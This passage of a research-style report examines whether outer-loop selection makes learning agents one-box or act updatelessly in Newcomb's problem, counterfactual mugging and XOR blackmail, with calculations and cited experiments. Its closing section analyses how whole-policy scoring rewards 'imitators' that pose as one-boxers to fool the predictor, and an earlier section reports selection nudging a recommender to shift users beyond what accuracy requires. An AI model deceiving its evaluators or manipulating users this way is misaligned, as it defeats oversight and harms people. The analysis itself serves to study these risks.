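Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. The method runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to another copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

The rotation separates the cost of cooperating from its benefit. A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the learner that arrives next receives the extra 1. If the previous occupant cooperated with probability m, the current one earns

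m − p/2 − 1/2

on average. Its own p now only lowers its reward, as in the case where κ is 0, and by cooperating it improves a competitor's score. Selection therefore favors defection.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learners defected once they rotated. A developer who hopes to select one-boxers should avoid arrangements that accidentally have this effect, such as a scheduler that assigns each program to a new trading partner before the previous partner has responded to it.

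These tests had no predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. The environment responds only to the agent's previous move, so a learner with a discount factor above 1/2 would have cooperated without any outer loop. The experiments show that an outer loop can select for consequences that the inner learner ignores. The inner learner is in the same position as an agent in Newcomb's problem, because at a discount factor of 0 it treats its previous move as fixed. The experiments do not show what happens when the environment responds to the policy directly.

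An outer loop that credits sampled actions over a longer period can learn to cooperate with its own next move, but it would still two-box against a predictor that reads its policy. Context swapping would not discourage one-boxing if the predictor read each learner just before it played, because the predictor would fill the box for a one-boxer in any copy of the environment. Swapping removes the advantage of one-boxing only if the prediction stays with the copy, for example because the predictor studied the learner that was there before.

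### A recommender that changes its users

The most elaborate experiment in the paper simulates a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. That type of user then visits more or less often, depending on how much they liked the top article, and their interest in its topic grows. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the click, and it receives no reward for changing users.

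Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained independently with 20 trained under an outer loop that copied the most accurate networks every 10 steps. They ran this comparison in 20 trials. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and raised their accuracy. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. In most runs, a single type of user came to dominate the site within a few hundred steps.

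A more accurate recommender may change its users more just because it shows them what they like, so the experimenters also compared the shifts at equal accuracy. Networks under selection shifted their users more than the other networks did when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that the outer loop favored some influence on users beyond what accuracy alone would produce, which is a reason for caution when the environment consists of people. The evidence comes from a toy model whose users change by design, and the pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the makeup of the audience changed faster than its interests.

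Here, context swapping had no significant effect on the shifts under selection, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. The copies of the site start with the same users but develop differently. Users' tastes therefore differ between copies, and the best predictions for one copy may be wrong for the next one a network moves to.

### Outer loops against co-players that learn

The prisoner's dilemma test appears to have no published replication. Later researchers have instead added outer loops to games in which the other player learns, so the environment's response to a policy comes from another agent. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play an outer game in which each move is a complete policy for the next episode of an inner game. The reward for the move is the policy's return over that episode. The co-player then updates its own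 policy, and the outer agent chooses again.

Each outer action is a complete inner policy, so a method that credits actions in the outer loop credits whole policies. Lu and colleagues could therefore train the outer agent with PPO (a policy-gradient method) or a genetic algorithm. In the simple games, they calculated expected payoffs exactly instead of sampling moves, so the co-player responded to the action probabilities themselves. This setup is closer to a policy-reading predictor than the previous-move game is, although the co-player responds one episode late.

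In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outer agent learned to extort a co-player that only followed its own payoff gradient. An extortion strategy links the two players' payoffs so that the co-player does better by cooperating, but the extortioner gains more from that cooperation. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports scores for this method and a successor called Shaper. Mutual cooperation earns each player −1 a step, and mutual defection earns each −2. Shaper averaged −0.1 and its co-players −2.8, while the earlier method averaged −0.6 and its co-players −2.3. A naive-learning baseline ended at −2 for both players.

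When two of these outer agents trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Lu and colleagues first paired each agent only with simple learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other outer agents. Selecting policies by their returns can lead to exploitation or cooperation, depending on which agents respond to them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) has since applied the approach to agents built on large language models.

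### How quickly an inner learner abandons one-boxing

These outer agents replace the inner policy at every episode. In population-based training and most meta-learning, the inner learner also changes its own policy between selections. A calculation made for this report shows how quickly REINFORCE can undo a one-boxing disposition when the predictor reads the current p before each round.

Let the policy have one parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). As in the softmax policy with one parameter for each action, the average update is −5αp(1 − p), so at a learning rate α of 0.1, θ falls by 0.5p(1 − p) per round on average. Let o be the odds of one-boxing, p/(1 − p). If each update equals its average, the number of updates before p falls to 0.5 is about

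(o − 1/o + 2 ln o) / 5α

An agent that starts at p = 0.99 has odds of 99, so it takes about (99 + 9.2)/0.5 = 216 updates. An agent that starts at 0.999 takes about 2,000.

The decline is slow at first and then rapid. Starting from 0.99, p is still about 0.98 after 100 updates and 0.90 after 190. It falls below 0.5 at about update 216 and has dropped to 0.08 by update 250.

Individual learners vary widely around this average. At p = 0.99, one-boxing with a full box raises θ by only 0.01, whereas two-boxing with a full box lowers it by about 1.5, which takes p to 0.96 in one step. About half of such learners never two-box in their first 100 rounds, after which their p has risen to about 0.995. An outer loop can select on this variation, which is one reason a large population helps.

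The formula also applies to the inner learners in the previous-move game, which use the same kind of policy. Their rewards are a tenth as large, so the decline from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 216 updates at a learning rate of 1 and about 21,600 at a rate of 0.01. Krueger and colleagues started their learners at rates between 0.01 and 1. Since the outer loop copied learning rates along with parameters, it could favor learners that were slow to change as well as cooperative ones.

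### Selecting slower learning

Suppose that an outer loop scores each learner by its total payoff over 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem. The average path gives these results:

| Starting p | Learning rate | p after 1,000 rounds | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 6.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 10.0 |

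A low learning rate helps a learner only if it starts out almost certain to one-box. Selection would favor learners with both traits, or learners that start so close to certainty that their learning rate hardly matters. In both cases, selection protects one-boxing by preventing the inner learner from learning about the boxes.

A small experiment with the video game Pong provides an extreme example of selection against learning. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, divided the screen into three regions and used reward signals that gave either 0 or 1 while the ball was in each region. They trained a separate network on each signal and repeatedly eliminated the signals that led to the worst results on a chosen goal. When the goal was to lose points, the surviving signal was 0 in all three regions. With no reward to learn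 from, the network kept playing badly and losing points.

Freezing a learner is a poor solution if it also has to learn other things. A trading program that never updates may keep its one-boxing disposition but continue to use last year's prices. An outer loop that scored the program on its whole job would penalize it for using outdated prices. The developer could avoid this by giving different parts of the policy different learning rates.

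### Selecting internal rewards

The outer loop can also leave the learning rate alone and change what the inner learner finds rewarding. Suppose it adds an internal bonus b whenever the agent one-boxes. The inner learner then compares 10p + b with 10p + 5, and the average change in θ becomes

α(b − 5)p(1 − p)

A bonus above 5 reverses the drift, so ordinary REINFORCE learns to one-box. At b = 10 it climbs from p = 0.01 to 0.5 in about 216 updates. A bonus of 4 does not reverse the drift but makes it five times slower. Small increases in b can therefore raise a learner's total payoff even before the bonus reaches 5, so selection can increase b gradually. The outer loop counts only the money from the boxes toward the score, not the bonus.

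Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed separating the two kinds of reward in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They start with a distribution of environments and a fitness function, which scores an agent's complete history. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when a particular learner trains on it in those environments, so it depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as the task.

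In their main example, a Q-learner lives in a small grid for 75,000 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best function based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, with the agent receiving 0.04 less reward when it was hungry and thirsty than when it was only hungry. Agents with much stronger rewards for drinking stayed near the water and ate too little. A bonus for one-boxing would work similarly, by making the inner learner value something that contributes to the score only through the environment's response.

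An exhaustive search of this kind is impractical for large reward functions. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues represent the reward function as a neural network that receives the agent's whole history, and adjust it by gradient ascent on the return over a lifetime of many episodes. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moved when the next lifetime began. The learned rewards were meant to send the agent to places it had not visited until it found the goal, and then back to the goal in later episodes. In other tests, rewards learned with one kind of agent still worked for agents with different learning algorithms.

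However, this method may not discover the bonus for one-boxing. Zheng and colleagues' update multiplies the lifetime return by the slope of the log-probability of each sampled action, and then by the effect of the internal reward on the policy parameters. Its derivation assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the update leaves out the direct effect of p on the box in the same round, just as REINFORCE does. The update can pick up part of the effect if an action changes later policies through learning and the predictor then reads those policies. An outer loop that runs complete lifetimes with different values of b and compares their totals also includes the direct effect.

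In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved internal rewards in two games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup, five players collect apples, which grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy players destroy the crop. Each player had a small reward network that turned the recent or expected rewards of all five players into an internal reward. Reinforcement learning trained the policies on the sum of internal and external rewards, while population-based training selected the reward networks.

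Results depended on how the experimenters matched the players and what they scored:

| Reward network | Matching | What selection scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Own return | No apples to speak of in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | Own return | No improvement |
| One per player | Random | Own return | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate in Harvest |
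| One per player | Cooperators with cooperators | Own return | Very high |
| One shared by all five | Random | The group's return | Very high |

With random matching, a player whose reward network favors cleaning mostly benefits strangers who compete with it, as with context swapping, so there is little selection pressure to keep the network. Matching cooperators with one another returns more of the benefit to them. Scoring a shared network on the group's return works without such matching, because the score includes everyone's apples.

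The failure of matching without reward networks is especially relevant to Newcomb's problem. Population-based training also copies the policies of successful players, so selection could have favored cooperative policies directly. But selection acted on a player only after 4 million steps of experience, and ordinary learning probably erased any cooperative tendency in that time. The previous-move game needed short intervals between rounds of selection for the same reason. An internal reward survives long intervals better because the inner learner learns from it without changing it. Wang and colleagues assumed that players could see one another's rewards perfectly, which will seldom be true outside a simulation.

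### Selecting a better learning rule

A third possibility is an inner learner that compares policies itself. For example, it could play 50 rounds at p = 0.1 and 50 at p = 0.9, record the average payoff for each, and keep the better policy. The two averages are about 5.5 and 9.5 against a policy-reading predictor, so the learner keeps p = 0.9. It averages 9.3 over 1,000 rounds, including the 100 trial rounds.

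A fixed one-boxer earns 10, so selection in this one environment would not favor the more elaborate rule. That changes if the environments differ. Suppose that in half of all lifetimes nobody reads the policy and a coin toss fills the box. Two-boxing then averages 10 and one-boxing 5. A learner that compares the two policies will almost always discover this in its first 100 rounds, and it averages 9.3 in both kinds of lifetime:

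| Learner | Predictor reads the policy | Coin fills the box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed one-boxer | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Fixed two-boxer | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Learner that compares policies | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Slow learning and a fixed bonus for one-boxing do no better than the fixed one-boxer here, because both make the agent one-box in every lifetime. To do better, an outer loop would have to change how the inner learner assigns credit.

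Researchers have already used outer loops to learn parts of a learning rule. Zheng and colleagues list work on learning discount factors, auxiliary tasks and the objective the learner maximizes. Some of these changes would not be enough to produce one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A higher discount factor, for example, would help in the previous-move game but not against a predictor that reads the learner's policy.

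It is less clear how selection would arrive at a rule that compares policies if it had to work through small changes. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes how evolution might gradually improve learning rules in general. A population begins by learning from explicit rewards. Mutations occasionally let other information affect learning, and selection keeps those that help, so the species slowly comes to rely less on reward. In Newcomb's problem, such information might be a record of which policy the agent was following when it received each payoff, though this is only a conjecture about how the proposal would carry over.

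Variety in training also mattered in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), where Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained neural networks to adapt to an opponent within an episode without any change to their weights. Each episode was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In half the episodes a network met another learning network, and in the other half it met a simple opponent whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were chosen at random. The network did not know which kind it faced. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the weights slowly, while the adaptation within each episode served as a fast inner learner.

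The networks learned to cooperate. When the experimenters told them who the opponent was, or removed the simple opponents, they ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation through three stages. Facing varied opponents, the networks first learned to adapt within an episode. An adaptive player can be extorted, so a new network trained against one learned to extort it. When two extorting networks then trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

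One of the two training methods in that study, A2C, credits single actions. It succeeded because the opponent saw every move and could respond within the same episode, so the benefits of cooperating reached the learner as later rewards. A predictor that reads the policy provides no such later reward.

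## How far the selected behavior is updateless

Besides one-boxing, updateless decision theory recommends leaving money in a box the agent can see into, and paying a stranger over a coin toss the agent has already lost. If selection by total return favors one-boxing for the same reason the theory does, it should favor these choices too. It does in some setups, but a small change in how a developer runs the trials can reverse the result.

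### The argument and its premises

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has several versions. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a 2019 post by Abram Demski, describes version 1.0 as an agent that takes one observation at a time. For each observation, it chooses the action that would be best for its code to produce, judged by the beliefs it held beforehand. In version 1.1, the agent first finds the best complete mapping from observations to actions and then follows it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls this idea policy selection and counts it as one of two recent insights in decision theory.

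Version 1.1 resembles whole-policy scoring, which suggests the following argument:

1. Selection by total return finds the policy with the highest average return.
2. That average is the policy's ex ante value, meaning its expected return before it observes anything.
3. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy with the best ex ante value.
4. Selection by total return therefore produces updateless behavior.

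The first premise is only roughly true, because a search can get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose an agent sees a red or a green light, each half the time, and presses a left or a right button. A predictor pays 10 if the policy presses left under both lights, 6 if it presses right under both, and nothing otherwise. In a population that always presses right, a mutation that changes one response lowers the score from 6 to 0, so only a mutation that changes both at once can reach 10. Version 1.1 would choose left under both lights. A version 1.0 agent that expected itself to press right under the other light would press right under this one too, so a search by single mutations can settle on the same policy as version 1.0.

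The third premise is safe for a single agent that is uncertain only about ordinary facts. Demski thinks the theory really makes sense only in such cases. Two updateless agents would each want to settle on a policy first, so that the other had to respond to it, and so both would hurry to decide while knowing as little as possible. If candidates play against one another, a policy's average return also depends on which other policies are in the population, so there is no single ex ante value to select for.

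The second premise is the main difficulty. A policy's average return over the scored episodes equals its ex ante value only if those episodes include every situation the policy may meet, in the right proportions, and reflect how the policy itself affects which situations arise.

### A full box that two-boxers never see

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Topper simulated, the predictor fills the larger box if it expects the agent to take only that box when it sees that both are full. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes when they see that both are full. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a functional agent one-boxes because it considers how its response to a full box affects its chance of ever seeing one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of one-boxing on a full box earns an average of $990,010 and a policy of two-boxing earns an average of $11,000,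 assuming the agent takes the smaller box whenever the larger one is empty.

Now let the boxes hold 10 and 5, and let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes when it sees both full. A policy-reading predictor fills the larger box with probability p, so the average return is

V(p) = p(15 − 5p) + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p − 5p²

Expected return rises from 5 to 10 as the probability of one-boxing, p, goes from 0 to 1, so scoring whole policies favors one-boxing. Per-action learning pushes the agent toward two-boxing, because an agent that sees a full box gets 5 more by taking both. At p = 0.5, the true slope of expected return with respect to p is +5, while REINFORCE's estimate averages −2.5.

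As p falls, the agent sees full boxes less often and has fewer chances to learn how to respond to them. At p = 0 it never sees one, so a Q-learner that has stopped exploring and prefers two-boxing on a full box never updates that preference. It earns 5 in every round, and nothing in its records shows that its response to a full box is the reason.

A complete policy's total return can depend on what the policy would do in situations it never faces. A candidate that would two-box on a full box scores 5, and one that would one-box scores 10, so selection removes the first candidate because of an action it never takes.

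However, the pressure is weak near pure one-boxing. The slope of V is 10(1 − p), so a candidate with p = 0.9 averages 9.95, almost as much as a pure one-boxer. When it two-boxes, it gets 15 if the box is full and 5 if the predictor left it empty. An inner learner could therefore drift a good deal toward two-boxing before its score fell much.

Selection also doesn't shape responses to situations that its favored policies never encounter. With a perfect predictor, a pure one-boxer never sees an empty box. Mutations can then change its response to an empty box until it would leave the smaller box and get nothing. Both responses also have the same ex ante value, so updateless theory doesn't favor either one. If the predictor is wrong in 1% of rounds, the bad response lowers the average return by 0.05 per round, which a developer would need many trials to detect.

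### Paying for a toss that has already landed

Counterfactual mugging is a harder test, because the agent must give up money after learning that it can gain nothing in return. In the version that Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced, a trustworthy predictor called Omega has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being a payer is worth

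0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and being a refuser is worth 0. After tails, paying just costs $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential theory both refuse, and updateless theory pays.

If each candidate plays many rounds with its own independent coin tosses, candidates that pay average about 4,950 per round and those that refuse average 0. Scoring whole policies therefore favors paying, as updateless theory does.

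Per-action learning favors refusing to pay. The agent's only decision comes on tails, where paying returns −$100 and refusing returns $0. On heads the agent does nothing, so no action receives credit for the $10,000. A more accurate forecast would not help, because the agent makes no choice on heads for Omega to copy. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, per-action learning one-boxes if the forecast copies the agent's actual choice often enough.

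Repetition helps a per-action learner only if Omega responds to the agent's history. Suppose Omega pays on heads if the agent paid the last time it was asked. Paying 100 on tails then earns the agent 10,000 for every heads before the next tails, so a learner with a discount factor above about 0.02 will learn to pay. If Omega reads the policy instead, repetition gives a per-action learner no reason to start paying.

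In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that an agent could learn how Omega behaves. Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do in a different situation, and it is unclear what observation could reveal this. An agent that always pays receives $10,000 every time the coin lands heads and one that always refuses receives nothing, so neither sees what the other policy would bring. Kosoy says that a predictor that responds to the agent's action probabilities is hard to discover for a similar reason.

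An outer loop avoids this obstacle because it has both agents' records, which can show that payers do better on heads even if no agent has learned why. Kosoy suggests another solution, letting the agent make binding commitments so that it can try one and observe the response. She also questions whether the problem is a fair test and whether every sophisticated agent should be able to solve it. These questions matter little to a developer who doesn't expect to encounter anyone like Omega.

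The developer must also count rounds in which the agent made no decision, which training records often omit. In counterfactual mugging, the agent decides only in the tails rounds, where payers average −100 and refusers 0. Dropping the heads rounds has the same effect as updating on tails, so the developer would select refusers despite scoring complete policies.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) gives an example that raises the same issue. A creator wants flowers and runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but better than never existing. Suppose that running is worth 10 to the agent, planting reduces this by 5, and the creator mistakenly runs 1% of the agents that will not plant. Across all the times the creator considers running them, planters then average 5 and non-planters average 0.1. But if the developer averages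 only over agents that ran, non-planters score 10 and planters 5, so the developer has to include the agents that never ran and score them as 0.

Whether selection favors paying also depends on the mix of predictors. A commenter under Nesov's post imagines "No-mega," who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega and nothing to people who would pay. If a share n of encounters are with No-mega and the rest with Omega, payers average $4,950(1 − n) and refusers $10,000n. Payers do better only if n is below about 0.33. Selection will reflect the mix the developer uses in training, which may not be the mix the agent meets later.

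### A letter that arrives only when something is wrong

In counterfactual mugging, the updateless choice is to pay. In XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, it is to refuse. A homeowner has heard a rumor that the house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these statements holds:

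- The house has no termites, and the owner will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the owner will not pay.

An evidential agent who has received the letter pays, because paying is proof that the house has no termites. A causal agent refuses because paying cannot affect whether the house has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional agent also refuses, since its response to the letter changes how often letters arrive but not how often houses get termites.

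An agent trained by per-action learning pays if the sender predicts the agent's actual choice. Whenever a letter comes and the agent pays, the house has no termites and the return is −1,000. Whenever the agent refuses, the house has termites and the return is −1,000,000. A Q-learner that tries both actions will learn these two values and pay from then on.

To score complete policies, suppose that 1% of houses have termites:

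| Policy | Rounds with a letter | Average cost of payments | Average cost of termites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 99% | $990 | $10,000 | $10,990 |
| Always refuse | 1% | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Paying adds $990 to the average cost and prevents no damage, so whole-policy scoring favors refusing. A payer still gets termites in 1% of rounds, but never pays in those rounds because no letter arrives.

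The two methods can push behavior in opposite directions, and REINFORCE without a baseline is an example. The average return has a slope of −990 in p, the probability of paying, so policies that pay less often earn more on average. But REINFORCE's average update is +9,010, which makes paying more likely. Refusals followed by termites contribute +10,000 to that update, and payments contribute −990.

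A predictor that tracks the agent's actual choice leads per-action learning to the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but away from it here. If the sender knows only the agent's probabilities and makes an independent draw from them, the agent's actual choice carries no further information about termites. Refusing is then better by $1,000 after any letter, and per-action learning refuses. But when p is 0.5, a forecast that copies the action in just 3% of cases is enough to make paying look better. Both results fit Finnveden's view that reinforcement learners without a model of the world learn to do what evidential theory recommends in most or all situations.

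Kosoy argues that a different kind of learner could get XOR blackmail right within a single lifetime. It uses incomplete models, which predict some events and leave others open, and acts on the one that guarantees the best payoff. In one model, termites occur at a fixed rate whatever the agent does. If that rate is 1%, refusing to pay guarantees an average loss of at most $10,000. In a second model, paying after a letter ensures there are no termites. This model fits everything the agent has observed, but it does not predict whether a letter will come, so it guarantees nothing better than a loss of $1,000,000. The agent therefore acts on the first model and refuses. Like whole-policy scoring, this method takes account of the rounds without a letter.

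### One coin toss for every candidate

A developer who compared payers and refusers in XOR blackmail would get very noisy results, because termites are rare and expensive. If each candidate had its own houses, the developer would need about 81,000 rounds before the expected difference was twice its standard error. The usual remedy is to give all candidates the same random events. With the same houses, a payer falls $1,000 behind a refuser in each round without termites and never catches up, so a few rounds are enough.

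In counterfactual mugging, this remedy can remove the reason to pay. Suppose the developer tosses the coin once and uses the result for every candidate in every generation, so that the scores reflect only one branch. If the coin lands tails, payers lose 100 each time and refusers lose nothing, so selection favors refusing. If it lands heads, selection favors candidates that would pay, although Omega never asks any of them to.

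Nesov's original problem is of this kind. In a postscript, he asks readers to assume that Omega will never return and that the coin is deterministic, so it comes up tails in practically every branch of reality. Candidates scored under these conditions would all face tails, and those that refuse to pay would score highest. Updateless theory still recommends paying, because the agent initially gave heads a probability of one half.

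A mathematical fact can also serve as the coin. For example, Omega could ask for $100 if the millionth decimal digit of π is even and offer $10,000 if it is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit may reasonably consider even and odd equally likely, but a developer cannot rerun training in a world where the digit is different.

The developer could instead use a different digit in each round. About half of them will be odd, so a policy that treats all digits alike does best by paying. But this works only if the digits are new. If the same 100 digits return in every generation and the policy can tell them apart, selection can adjust its response to each one separately. The policy can then refuse on the even digits, which saves 100 each time and loses nothing because those digits are never odd. It can still be willing to pay on the odd digits, which brings 10,000 each time without Omega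 ever collecting. Such a policy averages 5,000 on the training digits, compared with 4,950 for one that always pays. It refuses every time Omega actually asks, because selection has in effect updated on the digits by fitting the policy to them.

### Ranks, growth and shared risk

Even with a separate coin for each candidate, the result depends on how the developer uses scores to decide which candidates to keep and copy. Suppose that 50 candidates pay, 50 refuse, and each plays one round. About 25 payers gain 10,000, the 50 refusers get 0, and the other 25 payers lose 100. The outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In this example, both groups would consist entirely of payers, so the share of payers would not change. A rule that kept the best 60 candidates would keep 25 payers and 35 refusers, and paying would become less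 common.

These rules use only the order of the scores, so a gain of 10,000 counts for no more than a gain of 1. Letting each candidate play more rounds before ranking solves this. After ten tosses, only one payer in 1,024 has lost money overall, and the rest rank above all refusers.

Copying in proportion to the scores does take account of their size, but it has a different problem when candidates share their luck. Suppose that Omega offers only 120 on heads in exchange for 100 on tails, and that every candidate begins each generation with 200. Payers end with 320 or 100, which averages 210, and refusers always end with 200. The table shows how the ratio of payers to refusers changes:

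| | Separate toss for each candidate | One new toss per generation for all |
|---|---|---|
| In one generation | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 1.6 after heads, 0.5 after tails |
| In 100 generations with 50 heads | Multiplied by about 130 | Multiplied by about 0.000014 |

Good and bad luck average out within each generation when tosses are separate, but multiply over time when the toss is shared. One heads followed by one tails then leaves the ratio of payers to refusers at 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its former value. Payers gain on refusers in only about 3% of training runs with a shared toss, even though paying has the higher expected return in every generation.

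Evolutionary economists have studied this difference for decades. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) shows that a fixed environment selects the type with the most expected offspring, while a randomly changing one selects individuals who are more averse to risks shared by the whole population than to independent risks. Heller and Nehama describe one common form of the result, in which the fastest-growing type maximizes the average logarithm of its payoff for shared risks and the plain average for independent ones. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn, 2003) offers a proof that populations with any preference other than logarithmic utility will almost certainly disappear relative to a population that has it.

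Under shared risk, the type that grows fastest may be one that randomizes. In the example with 120 and 100, a type whose members each pay with probability 1/6 ends with an average of 220 after heads and about 183 after tails. In the long run, this type grows slightly faster than the refusers and much faster than the payers. Biologists call this bet-hedging. An updateless agent maximizing expected return would always pay, so selection under shared risk leads to a different policy.

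With Omega's original sums, the difference hardly matters. If everyone shares a new toss in each generation, payers still outgrow refusers as long as each candidate begins with more than about 101. Heads pays a hundred times what tails costs, so the loss could outweigh the gain only if it were nearly ruinous. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) points out that bet-hedging does not apply to a gamble that happens once. A developer who runs a single round of selection after a single shared toss gets whichever type that toss favored.

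Later theory suggests that the form of the shared risk matters too. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* models a population in continuous time. Its formula treats shared changes in birth and death rates as ordinary expected utility, separately from disasters that suddenly cut the population. Training that copies every candidate at once after one toss is probably closer to the disaster case. The simplest precaution is to average each candidate's score over many independent tosses before copying any of them.

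### Predictions made before training

Some predictors make their forecast before the developer has created any candidates, like the trading partner who forecasts in January which program a company will choose in March. The forecast is then the same for every candidate and doesn't affect how they rank, so selection favors two-boxing.

If the partner foresaw this, they left the opaque box empty, and the company earns 5. Updateless theory, applied to beliefs from before January, would recommend one-boxing, which would earn 10. In this respect selection resembles a causal reasoner who picks a program at the start of training, because it accounts for everything the program affects from then on but ignores correlations with earlier events.

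Selection can favor one-boxing even when the forecast is made early, as long as the forecast differs between candidates. A partner who had the company's code and random seeds could run the whole training process in January, obtain a copy of each candidate, and prepare a separate box for it. One-boxers would then find full boxes and outscore two-boxers, even though the partner had prepared the boxes before the company trained any of the candidates.

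A company could also select among training methods. If it tried 20 methods and the partner made a separate forecast for each, the methods that produced one-boxers would earn 10 and the others 5. This would be expensive, and it would fail against a partner who had made one forecast for the whole company.

### How much to be updateless about

Selection is updateless only about events that vary between scored episodes, and only toward predictors whose responses vary with the candidate. Everything else enters every candidate's score in the same way, so selection takes it as given, as an updating agent does with its observations. By choosing what to vary, a developer also decides, perhaps without noticing, what the agent will be updateless about.

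Demski faces a similar choice in trying to build an updateless agent directly. His proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs longer. The agent runs the inductor for a short time f(n), uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, and then runs the inductor for the full time n. The policy specifies how to act on the later beliefs. If f(n) is the logarithm of n, for example, the agent chooses its policy after a tiny fraction of the full running time.

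In counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin, this agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to compute by time f(n), because both results still look possible when it chooses its policy. In XOR blackmail it learns to refuse, because no policy changes how often the disaster happens. It also one-boxes against a predictor with less computing power than its own, if it chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. This condition corresponds to the requirement that a predictor read the candidate during scoring.

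If the function f grows more slowly, the agent stays updateless about more facts, but it chooses its policy from cruder beliefs and takes longer to behave sensibly. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about f. In a comment, he says an agent that is too updateless could give up control to entities we do not think exist, while one that updates too much could miss chances to cooperate. Martín Soto replies that no general solution is possible, because knowing exactly which facts to ignore would require having already thought about all of them. He recommends studying the particular situations agents are likely to face.

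Whole-policy scoring puts the developer in much the same position. To get an agent that pays on every digit of π, they could simulate Omega with false digits, so that each digit came out even in some episodes and odd in others. But an agent trained in worlds with unreliable arithmetic might also ignore correct arithmetic when it had to set a price. Varying fewer digits would avoid this problem, but the agent would then refuse to pay wherever training had shown it only one branch.

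In the 2019 post, Demski still thinks it is wise to be updateless about ordinary facts but that this makes no sense for mathematical ones, and he is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently. He suggests that agents might learn to be updateless instead of starting from a fixed prior. Selection is one way to attempt this, but it guarantees good choices only in the situations it scored. A candidate whose one fixed instruction is to take only the opaque box gets the highest score in Newcomb's problem, but that instruction does not determine how it will respond to Omega or to the letter about the termites.

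## Selection for fooling the predictor, and whether one-boxing lasts

An agent that always one-boxes gets the highest score in Newcomb's problem only if no other candidate can fool the predictor. The largest payoff, 15, goes to an agent that takes both boxes after the predictor expected it to one-box. Whole-policy scoring counts that payoff no matter how the agent got it, so it rewards successful deception more than one-boxing.

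### What an imitator earns

An imitator is a candidate that shows the signs of a one-boxing disposition but takes both boxes. Suppose the predictor recognizes imitators with probability d and leaves the opaque box empty for them. They earn 5 when it does and 15 when it doesn't, so they average

15 − 10d

Let d be the share of imitators, which pose as one-boxers but take both boxes, that the predictor catches. If the boxes hold 10 and 5, imitators average 15 − 10d and genuine one-boxers earn 10, so one-boxing wins only if d is above one half. With the usual sums of $1,000,000 and $1,000, imitators average $1,001,000 − $1,000,000d, so the predictor only has to catch more than one in a thousand. If the predictor also rejects a share f of genuine one-boxers, d has to exceed f by more than one half with the smaller sums. For example, if it rejects 90% of imitators and 45% of one-boxers, imitators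 average 6 and one-boxers average 5.5.

Imitation can also develop gradually. Let z be how often a program claims, when the predictor asks, that it would one-box. Suppose the predictor gives weight w to the true probability p and the rest to the claim. The program then scores

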